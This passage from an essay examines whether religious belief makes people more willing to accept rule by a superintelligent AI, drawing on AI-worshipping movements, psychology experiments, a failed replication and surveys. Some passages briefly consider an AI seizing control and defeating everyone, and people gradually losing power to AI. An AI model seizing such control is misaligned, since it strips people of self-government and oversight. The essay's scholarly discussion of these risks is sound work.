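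Metz writes that the hope of building a new god is increasingly common among Silicon Valley researchers. Rayan Krishnan, whose company tests AI models, told him that people say it as a matter of fact, not as a joke. Camosy grants only that transhumanism has a foothold in Silicon Valley. Both may be right, because an engineer could talk about building a "machine God" and still want people to stay in charge of it.

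### Theta Noir and the Church of Molt

The Swedish magazine Fokus' *Anden i maskinen* (2026) names two other movements that worship AI as a god. One of them, Theta Noir, began as an art project, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Spirituality*, and its members include researchers, developers and artists. They revere MENA, a hypothetical future AI. Coyne's *AI nature cult* (2026) describes MENA as potentially omniscient, powerful and benevolent, which are almost exactly the qualities P2 requires.

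But Coyne's description makes MENA sound more like a spirit of nature than a king. Its followers hope AI will reveal overlooked connections between living things and help people take part in them. He compares this to the film *Avatar*, in which a moon's inhabitants communicate with its life source through a network of fungi. He finds no theory of how AI would do this. Many believers would call this idolatry, but an AI could reveal these connections without giving orders.

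The other movement is the Church of Molt, also known as Crustafarianism. AI agents came up with it in early 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. People had set up the agents, so it is hard to know how much of the religion was the agents' own idea. Either way, its first prophets were AI agents, so it provides little evidence about which rulers people would accept.

### Christians who think God wants people to build AI

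In *Logos-Like Machines*, published in the Catholic magazine *Crisis* in September 2026, Primeau (2026) thinks Christians should have expected AI and should welcome it, "in theory, at least". He starts from the belief that God made human beings in his image. In his view, the human mind reflects the *Logos*, the divine reason that Christians identify with Christ, and God has charged people with governing and cultivating the world. Since God creates, people made in his image create too. They built the camera, which imitates and extends the eye, and now they have built a convincing, though superficial, imitation of the intellect.

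Primeau has some sympathy for Christians who find this blasphemous, because pride often drives human invention. He notes that Genesis traces metalworking to the descendants of Cain, the first murderer. He also thinks that many of AI's inventors have fallen for transhumanism, which he calls "fatally infected with diabolical ambition".

Primeau's argument supports building AI but not obeying it. He admires AI as a product of the human calling to govern the world, and people who let an AI govern in their place would be giving up that calling. His premises therefore lead to much the same conclusion as Wright's, although Primeau is arguing for AI and Wright is warning about it.

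The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006 and independent of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, goes further in linking technology with salvation. Its members believe God has ordained science and technology as some of the means by which people will reach immortality and resurrection. Lincoln Cannon, its leading theologian, told Epstein that the resurrection of the dead and the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, are "the same thing" in his mind. When Epstein compared him with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, Cannon replied that Kurzweil would say God doesn't exist yet. Cannon thinks God already exists, so he doesn't need an AI to become God.

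Latter-day Saints also hope to become like God. A Mormon transhumanist therefore believes that people may grow to have minds far above ours. Cannon describes heaven as a community, and he would be disappointed by a superintelligence that kept people safe and happy but never let them become its equals.

Cannon argues that superhuman beings who survive are probably compassionate, but this doesn't support P4, the claim that an AI that seized control would probably be good. Cannon's reasoning is that if such beings each had enough power to destroy their whole civilisation, they would probably have killed one another unless they had also become more compassionate than we are. This has some force for a society of many powerful beings who can harm each other, but a single AI that had already defeated everyone else could survive without any compassion.

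Other Christians see AI as a tool for God's purposes. ABC's *Is it possible for an AI to 'hasten the coming'* (2025) discusses Gloo, a company led by former Intel chief executive Patrick Gelsinger, which is building a Christian AI and hopes to hasten Christ's return. People who share this hope expect Christ, rather than an AI, to rule. They also have reason to supervise AI, since the same programme mentions an AI priest that told people to baptise babies in Gatorade.

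### Why people describe AI as a god

Religious language about AI is much more common than AI churches. In *Blessed by the Algorithm* (2020), the anthropologist Beth Singler studied tweets in which people used the title phrase to describe their luck online. People might feel blessed when their video went viral or when a driving app offered them good jobs. One traveller used the phrase after getting an empty row on a long flight. Singler saw these tweets as signs that people think about AI in implicitly religious ways, even in supposedly secular societies. Many of the tweets were probably half joking, but a driver's income can depend on an app's hidden decisions, somewhat as a farmer's depends on rain. A driver who says "blessed" doesn't necessarily think the app has a right to make those decisions.

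Chatbots have since given people an AI they can talk to. In November 2025 the podcaster Joe Rogan suggested that Jesus might return as an AI, because "It reads your mind, and it loves you." For *Could AI be the next Jesus?*, Bernstein asked several writers why such ideas appeal to people. Meghan O'Gieblyn said that the gods of every tradition communicate with people, so it feels almost inevitable that people will describe another invisible, talking intelligence in religious terms. Bernstein also cites the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who noticed in 1985 that when a computer shows some human abilities, people tend to credit it with the rest. Rogan may be making this mistake when he says that an AI that reads your mind also loves you. In the same way, a lonely man may conclude that a chatbot cares about him because it correctly guesses what he is feeling.

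Webb Keane compares chatbots with the oracle at Delphi, a woman through whom the god Apollo was supposed to speak. But he thinks a chatbot seldom tells users the hard truths that a prophet would, because users always start the conversation and the chatbot is there to serve them. People who consult a chatbot in this way treat it as a source of wisdom while remaining its master. They might feel differently about an AI that could refuse them. Keane adds that crediting AI with divine powers strengthens the companies that sell it.

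In *The Guru in Your Pocket*, Shipley (2026) asks whether this private use of AI could begin a new kind of religious movement. He cites a Pew survey in which about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice. People now ask AI why suffering occurs and what kind of person they should become, questions they might once have taken to a priest. But they can still close the app and ask someone they know instead.

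Some of the grandest religious language about AI is about human beings. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) finds a "creedal note" in a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who writes that "we believe in" becoming fully human through technology. The historian Yuval Noah Harari came closer to describing a ruler in his 2016 book *Homo Deus*. As The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past* (2026) recounts, he expected people to make their next god in Silicon Valley, in the form of data systems that would be everywhere and all-powerful. His prediction does not mean that he wanted such a god.

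### How many people belong to these groups

| Group | What its members or leaders accept | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Way of the Future | Worship, with machines in charge or sharing control (2017); guidance (2023) | A "couple thousand", according to Levandowski |
| AGI House | Godlike results from AI, in Nixon's account | One house, with many visitors |
| Theta Noir | Worship of a future AI | Unknown |
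| Mormon Transhumanist Association | Technology as a means of becoming like God | Hundreds in the mid-2010s |

Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) repeats Levandowski's figure for the number of his followers, which nobody outside the church seems to have checked. Even if it is right, the Catholic Church has 1.4 billion members, or about 700,000 for each of his followers. The Latter-day Saints have more than 17 million members, and only a tiny fraction of them have joined the transhumanists.

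Established religion is also growing among the people who build AI. Members of a Catholic parish in San Francisco started the Hamilton Society, which holds intellectual discussions. According to Religion Watch's *Outspoken faith finds a niche in Silicon Valley*, attendance has risen from 40 at the first event to more than 600, and local clergy say many tech workers are joining their churches.

Membership figures may understate how many people sympathise with the new movements. AI and Faith points out that transhumanism mostly lacks the firm boundaries and central, charismatic leaders of groups such as Hare Krishna, so people can share its hopes without joining anything. A small group can also matter if its members build the technology. According to Metz, many of the founders and important researchers of OpenAI and Anthropic came to the earliest gatherings at AGI House. They may not agree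 with Nixon about the Second Coming, but they will have far more influence than Levandowski's followers over whether anyone builds a superintelligence and who controls it.

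## Whether religious people are more willing to accept decisions by AI

Levandowski's followers are too few to show how believers in general feel about AI. Nobody seems to have directly tested whether ordinary believers would extend their trust in God to an AI ruler, as the psychological version of the argument from religious acceptance predicts. But psychologists have tested whether thinking about God makes people more open to an AI's advice, and pollsters have asked religious people how much they trust AI.

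### Thinking about God and taking an AI's advice

Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, report eight experiments with 2,462 participants. They preregistered all eight, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting data so that they could not pick out flattering results afterwards.

Fuqua School of Business' *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI* describes how Karataş and Cutright tried to make some of the participants in each experiment think about God. In one experiment, half of the participants wrote about what God meant to them. In another, patients in the waiting room of a dental clinic heard either music that evoked God or secular music. The researchers also compared the choices of people nearer to a place of worship with those of people farther away.

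The participants then considered recommendations from a human and from an AI about things such as films, food, mutual funds, dental procedures and romantic partners. People usually prefer the human's recommendation, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. Karataş and Cutright found that people who had been thinking about God relied less on the human and were more willing to consider the AI. Cutright told her university that thinking about God does not reverse the strong preference for humans, but probably brings it closer to 50/50 in many situations.

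Karataş and Cutright looked for the reason in two of the experiments. They concluded that thinking about God makes people feel small, and that people who feel small notice how fallible human beings are. Someone who has just written about God may therefore be less impressed by another person's opinion of a mutual fund.

On this account, people become more accepting of AI because they lose some confidence in humans and AI is the available alternative, not because their trust in God carries over to it. Karataş and Cutright also tested whether people accept AI because it is mysterious in the way God is, and found no support for this.

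Distrust of people can make AI more attractive even if beliefs about God play no part. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) gave participants 30 situations, such as wanting revenge on someone or wanting to know when the light bulb was invented, and had them choose whether to turn to an AI, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. It concluded that trust in AI grows out of distrust of humans. But a believer who thinks humans are fallible could also distrust an AI because humans made it, as several of the Christian writers who compare AI to Babel do.

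Finally, Karataş and Cutright found the same pattern outside the laboratory, in data on the use of robo-advisors (programs that manage people's investments) by 53,563 people in 21 countries. The sample is large, but religion was not randomly assigned, so religious and secular people may also differ in age, wealth or access to human advisers. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

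### The failed replication

A year later, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five experiments that Karataş and Cutright had run online. They followed the original procedures closely and found almost no effect. FORRT's database of replications records the outcome as a failure in its entry *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*. The effect sizes in the first four experiments were *r* = 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00, and none of the five was statistically different from zero.

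The statistic *r* runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. Suppose half the participants in an experiment chose the AI. An *r* of 0.03 would then mean that about 51.5% chose it after thinking about God and 48.5% after thinking about something else. A difference that small, if it were real, might matter to a company that sells investment advice, but we would learn very little from it about how religion affects trust.

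Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, one of which needed patients in a dental clinic's waiting room. They also did not re-examine the robo-advisor data, and they could not explain why the published effects had not appeared. They concluded only that the evidence was less compelling than the original paper had suggested.

Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, proposed that the size of the effect could depend on whether participants had really done the task meant to bring God to mind, and on what they already thought of AI. Both are plausible. Someone who types three words about God to earn a small payment has probably not felt awe. And if people were already used to AI by the time of the replication, they would have had less aversion to it that thinking about God could reduce.

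Neither suggestion restores the finding in its original form, though. If researchers leave out everyone who wrote carelessly about God, the people who remain may be more devout than those in the comparison group, and random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. If the effect depends on disliking AI to begin with, it may shrink further as more people use AI every day. Moore and colleagues had also pointed out that any such condition must be hard to detect, because they had copied the original procedures so closely.

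Japanese researchers used a similar writing task in *How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences*. Participants wrote about either God or their daily activities, then judged art made by AI and made investment decisions. One study had 168 people from three religious groups, and another had 120 Christians and Shintoists. Writing about God made people feel smaller in both studies, as Karataş and Cutright would expect. But it did not make them think of humans as more imperfect or change their preferences about AI.

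The researchers suggest that many Japanese people see the divine as close to them and as less absolute than Western believers do. That may be right, but the studies were also small. With 60 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about half a standard deviation, so the studies could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Religious practice and moral advice from chatbots

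The experiments above try to change what people are thinking about for a few minutes. A lifetime of prayer might have a larger effect. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September for *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*. They asked, "How often do you seek moral advice from an AI chatbot?", with answers from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). They also asked how religious people considered themselves, and how often they prayed and attended services.

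People who were more religious asked chatbots for moral advice more often. The correlation with how religious people said they were was 0.21 in the first study and 0.27 in the second. The correlation with prayer and attendance was 0.31 and 0.33, about ten times the largest of the four effects that FORRT lists for the replication. Someone who prayed and attended services every day would score about two points higher, on average, than someone who never did either. The relationship remained after Zheng and colleagues adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics.

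This is weaker evidence for the psychological version than it first appears, because Zheng and colleagues mostly found other reasons for it. Religious people also took moral advice more often from 13 other sources that were neither AI nor religious. This general habit accounted for about 72% of the link between religious practice and asking a chatbot in the first study and 45% in the second. Someone who already asks a sister, a colleague and a neighbour for advice may simply have started asking a chatbot too. However, some people give higher answers to any question about how often they do something, which would make the habit look more important than it is.

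If the psychological version is right, people used to one superior mind should be looking for another to follow. Zheng and colleagues tested something close to this in their second study by measuring deference to authority. Religious people were much more deferential than others. But once the researchers took the other explanations into account, deferential people were no more likely to ask a chatbot for moral advice. Nor did it seem to matter whether people thought of chatbots as humanlike or believed moral questions have objective answers.

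One result favours the psychological version. Religious people were more likely to agree that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral questions, and this belief accounted for a little over a fifth of the link in both studies. In the second study, however, religious practice no longer clearly predicted the belief after adjusting for age, politics and the other background differences.

Zheng and colleagues also asked how easily people could get moral advice from other sources. The link between religious practice and asking a chatbot was stronger among people who had plenty of other advisers. That again suggests that religious people use the chatbot as one adviser among many, rather than because they have no pastor or friends to consult.

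The samples were mostly Christian, with only four Muslims and four Jews in each study, so the results provide little evidence about other religions. Because each participant answered at a single time, Zheng and colleagues cannot show that religion causes people to consult AI, and using AI may also affect how religious people are. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, researchers had 1,400 people read about advances either in AI or in other sciences, and found that reading about AI lowered religious conviction. If AI makes some of its heaviest users less religious, surveys will understate how open religious people initially were to it.

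### Powerlessness and styles of relying on God

Two older ideas in psychology help explain why belief in God could push people either towards an AI ruler or away from one. One is compensatory control, which Aaron Kay and colleagues proposed in 2008. People want to believe that the world is orderly. When they feel unable to control events, they can restore this belief by putting more faith in something external that seems to be in control, such as God or the government. In one of Kay's experiments, people who had recalled an event they could not control expressed more belief in a God who controls events.

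An AI that ran a country well could presumably meet the same need, but compensatory control does not imply that believers would want such an AI more than other people do. In 2010 Kay and other colleagues reported that God and government can substitute for each other, with faith in one rising when people lost faith in the other. A believer who is confident that God is in control should then feel less need for an AI to take charge than an atheist who has lost confidence in politicians and has no God to rely on instead.

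The evidence for compensatory control has weakened too. In 2018 Suzanne Hoogeveen, Kay and others repeated the experiment about belief in a controlling God with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States, and found no effect. Research on AI gives the idea little support. *Feeling powerful and less emotional* reports an experiment in which 229 people in China imagined either owning a company or having little power. The researchers concluded that a sense of power makes people less averse to services provided by AI, which is the opposite of what one would expect if people turned to AI because they felt helpless. This finding and compensatory control could both be true, because a company owner who has an AI answer letters is still in charge.

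In a 1988 study, Kenneth Pargament, an American psychologist of religion, and his colleagues asked church members how they dealt with problems and described three styles. Some people defer to God and wait for him to solve the problem. Others collaborate with God as a partner. A third group are self-directing and think God has given them the means to solve their problems themselves. Members who deferred more tended to have a lower sense of personal control and lower self-esteem, whereas collaborating was associated with greater competence.

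A man who has lost his job might pray and wait for an offer. Another might see himself as working with God, so he prays and sends out applications, following the hadith's advice to trust God and tie up the camel. Both believe in the same benevolent God and might give a pollster the same answer about how religious they are. But the psychological version of the claim, that relying on God gets people used to leaving decisions to a superior being, seems plausible only for the first man. The second is used to a superior partner who expects him to do his share, so he might welcome an AI's advice but resent its orders.

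Researchers who measure only how religious their participants are could therefore miss a real effect. If believers who leave their problems to God were more willing than atheists to accept an AI's rule, and believers who work with God to solve their problems were less willing, the two differences might cancel out. Zheng and colleagues measured deference to authority in general, which is not quite the same as leaving one's problems to God.

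### What surveys of believers have found

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 seem to contradict one another about whether religious people like AI. *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* reports a November 2025 survey of 1,514 American adults by Barna, a company that does research for churches. Barna asked how much they would trust AI's advice in various parts of life. Among practising Christians, 61% would completely or somewhat trust it to help them achieve financial stability, and 48% to help them grow spiritually. In nearly every area, they trusted AI more than non-practising Christians did. Of the practising Christians, 34% agreed that AI's spiritual advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's, compared with 30% of all adults.

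Yet 65% of practising Christians were also concerned about AI beginning to replace God, and 72% about it replacing pastors. Pastors were much warier, and only 12% of the 442 whom Barna surveyed that December would trust AI with spiritual growth. They may know better than others how spiritual advice can go wrong, since they give it for a living, but they also have jobs to protect.

These figures call for some caution, partly because Barna produced the series with Gloo, which is building a Christian AI. Barna has also found that practising Christians use AI more than most Americans do, with 44% using it often or very often in their personal lives. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reviews several studies in which people who knew AI better viewed it more favourably. So practising Christians may trust AI because they use it, rather than because of their faith.

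Other researchers have found that more religious people have more negative attitudes toward AI. In *God or the Machine?* (2026), they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans about anxiety over AI, and 411 religious Americans about whether AI is a threat. They think the negative attitudes may have to do with people's social identity and their objections to interfering with nature. They asked the Americans about two beliefs that religious leaders often bring up when they warn about AI: that God made people in his image and that people should not play God.

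Palm and colleagues also cite a study by Fel and Kozak in which strongly religious Polish students seemed more prone than others to fear AI. But Fel and Kozak (2025) later found that Christians' emotions about AI were moderate and slightly more positive than negative, while non-believers had the most varied and intense feelings.

Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a September 2025 survey of 1,200 American Protestant churchgoers. According to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI's impact on Christianity*, 61% agreed with the statement "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity," including 67% of those with evangelical beliefs and 55% of the rest. People who attended church at least four times a month were slightly less likely to disagree than those who attended one to three times (26% and 31%). More committed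 Protestants thus seem more worried, but about the future of Christianity, which less committed people have less reason to worry about.

The findings seem to conflict largely because the researchers asked different questions. Zheng and colleagues asked whether people consult AI. Barna asked about trust in its advice and, separately, about fear of it as a rival to God. The Chilean survey asked about anxiety. Someone can ask a chatbot how to apologise to her brother and still dread what AI will do to her church.

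Of these surveys, a Pew Research Center poll of about 5,000 Americans comes closest to covering government. Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025) reports that respondents largely welcomed AI for forecasting the weather or tackling fraud, but did not want it to decide how to govern the country. 73% thought it should play no role in advising people about their faith in God.

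A rough calculation suggests that most religious Americans shared that last opinion. About 29% of American adults have no religion. Even if all of them wanted AI to stay out of matters of faith, at least another 44% of adults must have been religious people who agreed, which is about six in ten of the 71% who have a religion. This is hard to reconcile with Barna's finding that nearly half of practising Christians would trust AI with their spiritual growth. Some people may be willing to use a tool they think should not exist, or they may trust themselves, but not other people, to use it wisely.

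Polls give less evidence that believers fear superintelligence. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but that figure includes both believers and non-believers. No survey seems to have covered whether believers would accept permanent rule by an AI, even a benevolent one.

### Why a film tip is a poor guide to a ruler

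People can choose whether to listen to an AI that recommends films or invests their savings, but a permanent AI ruler would make decisions for them either way. If Mara dislikes a film an AI recommended, she loses at most two hours, and she can turn it off and ask a friend next time. If a robo-advisor invests her savings badly, she loses more, but she can still close the account.

The experiments also compare an AI with another human adviser. If Mara thinks that humans are fallible, she has a reason to prefer the AI's tip to her cousin's. But when an AI offers to rule, the alternative is that Mara and her fellow citizens keep governing themselves. To prefer the AI's rule, she would have to think that people make mistakes and also that they should lose the power to make them. Many religious people conclude from human fallibility that nobody should have too much power, and this is a reason to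 oppose rule by an AI too, since people chose its goals.

Accepting small recommendations might still lead to accepting larger ones. Someone who has followed an AI's advice about films, then investments, then her marriage may not notice when she no longer has a choice. Kulveit and colleagues think people could gradually lose power to AI in this way. But it could happen to anyone who finds the advice good, and none of the evidence so far shows that belief in God makes it much more likely.

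### An experiment that would test the prediction

Researchers could test the psychological version more directly by describing the same ruler to everyone but changing what kind of being it is. Participants would read about a country whose ruler knows far more than anyone else there, cares about each citizen, and has kept the peace for fifty years. A third would read that the ruler is God, a third that it is an unusually wise human, and a third that it is an AI. Half of each group would read that the citizens can vote to remove the ruler, and the other half that they can never remove it. Everyone would then say whether the citizens had lost anything important by living under this ruler.

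In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, participants read either that AI would probably far exceed human intelligence or that it would never match it, then rated how moral, trustworthy and safe they expected AI to be. The new experiment would need similar ratings, because a believer who reads that the ruler is God will assume he is perfectly good, whatever the description says. If believers preferred God's rule only because they rated him as kinder and wiser than the AI, they would be judging both rulers by the same qualities. If they still preferred God's rule after the researchers adjusted for those ratings, something else would matter to them, such as loyalty or God's right to rule.

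The human ruler is there because some people might object to any ruler they could not remove, and others only to a machine. The table gives invented percentages of participants who say that the citizens have lost nothing important under a permanent ruler:

| Permanent ruler | Non-believers | Believers, if trust carries over | Believers, if only God is acceptable | Believers, if they object to machines |
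|---|---|---|---|---|
| God | 25% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Wise human | 15% | 45% | 15% | 45% |
| AI | 15% | 45% | 15% | 15% |

Only the results in the third column would support the psychological version. If believers accepted a wise human but not an AI, as in the last column, they would have extended their trust in God to a person but not to a machine, perhaps because they saw the machine as an idol.

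The versions with a vote would show how much permanence matters. If 45% of believers accepted a permanent AI and 50% accepted one that citizens could remove, the power to remove it would make little difference to them. If the figures were 15% and 60%, many believers would accept an AI in government only if citizens could remove it.

Many believers would say that a God whom citizens can vote out is not God. The researchers could instead describe a people whom God governs directly but who may ask him for a king, as in 1 Samuel. They should also ask believers whether they usually leave their problems to God or work on them with him, since Pargament's distinction suggests that the two groups would answer differently.

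To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between believers and non-believers, the experiment would need about 400 believers and 400 non-believers for each of the six versions of the story. That is 4,800 people, nearly twice as many as took part in Karataş and Cutright's eight experiments combined.

People may not know how they would feel about a ruler they have only read about. A second study could have them play a game for real money in which an AI manager divides each group's earnings and half of the groups can vote to dismiss it. The researchers could then test whether believers would sell that vote for less than other people would.
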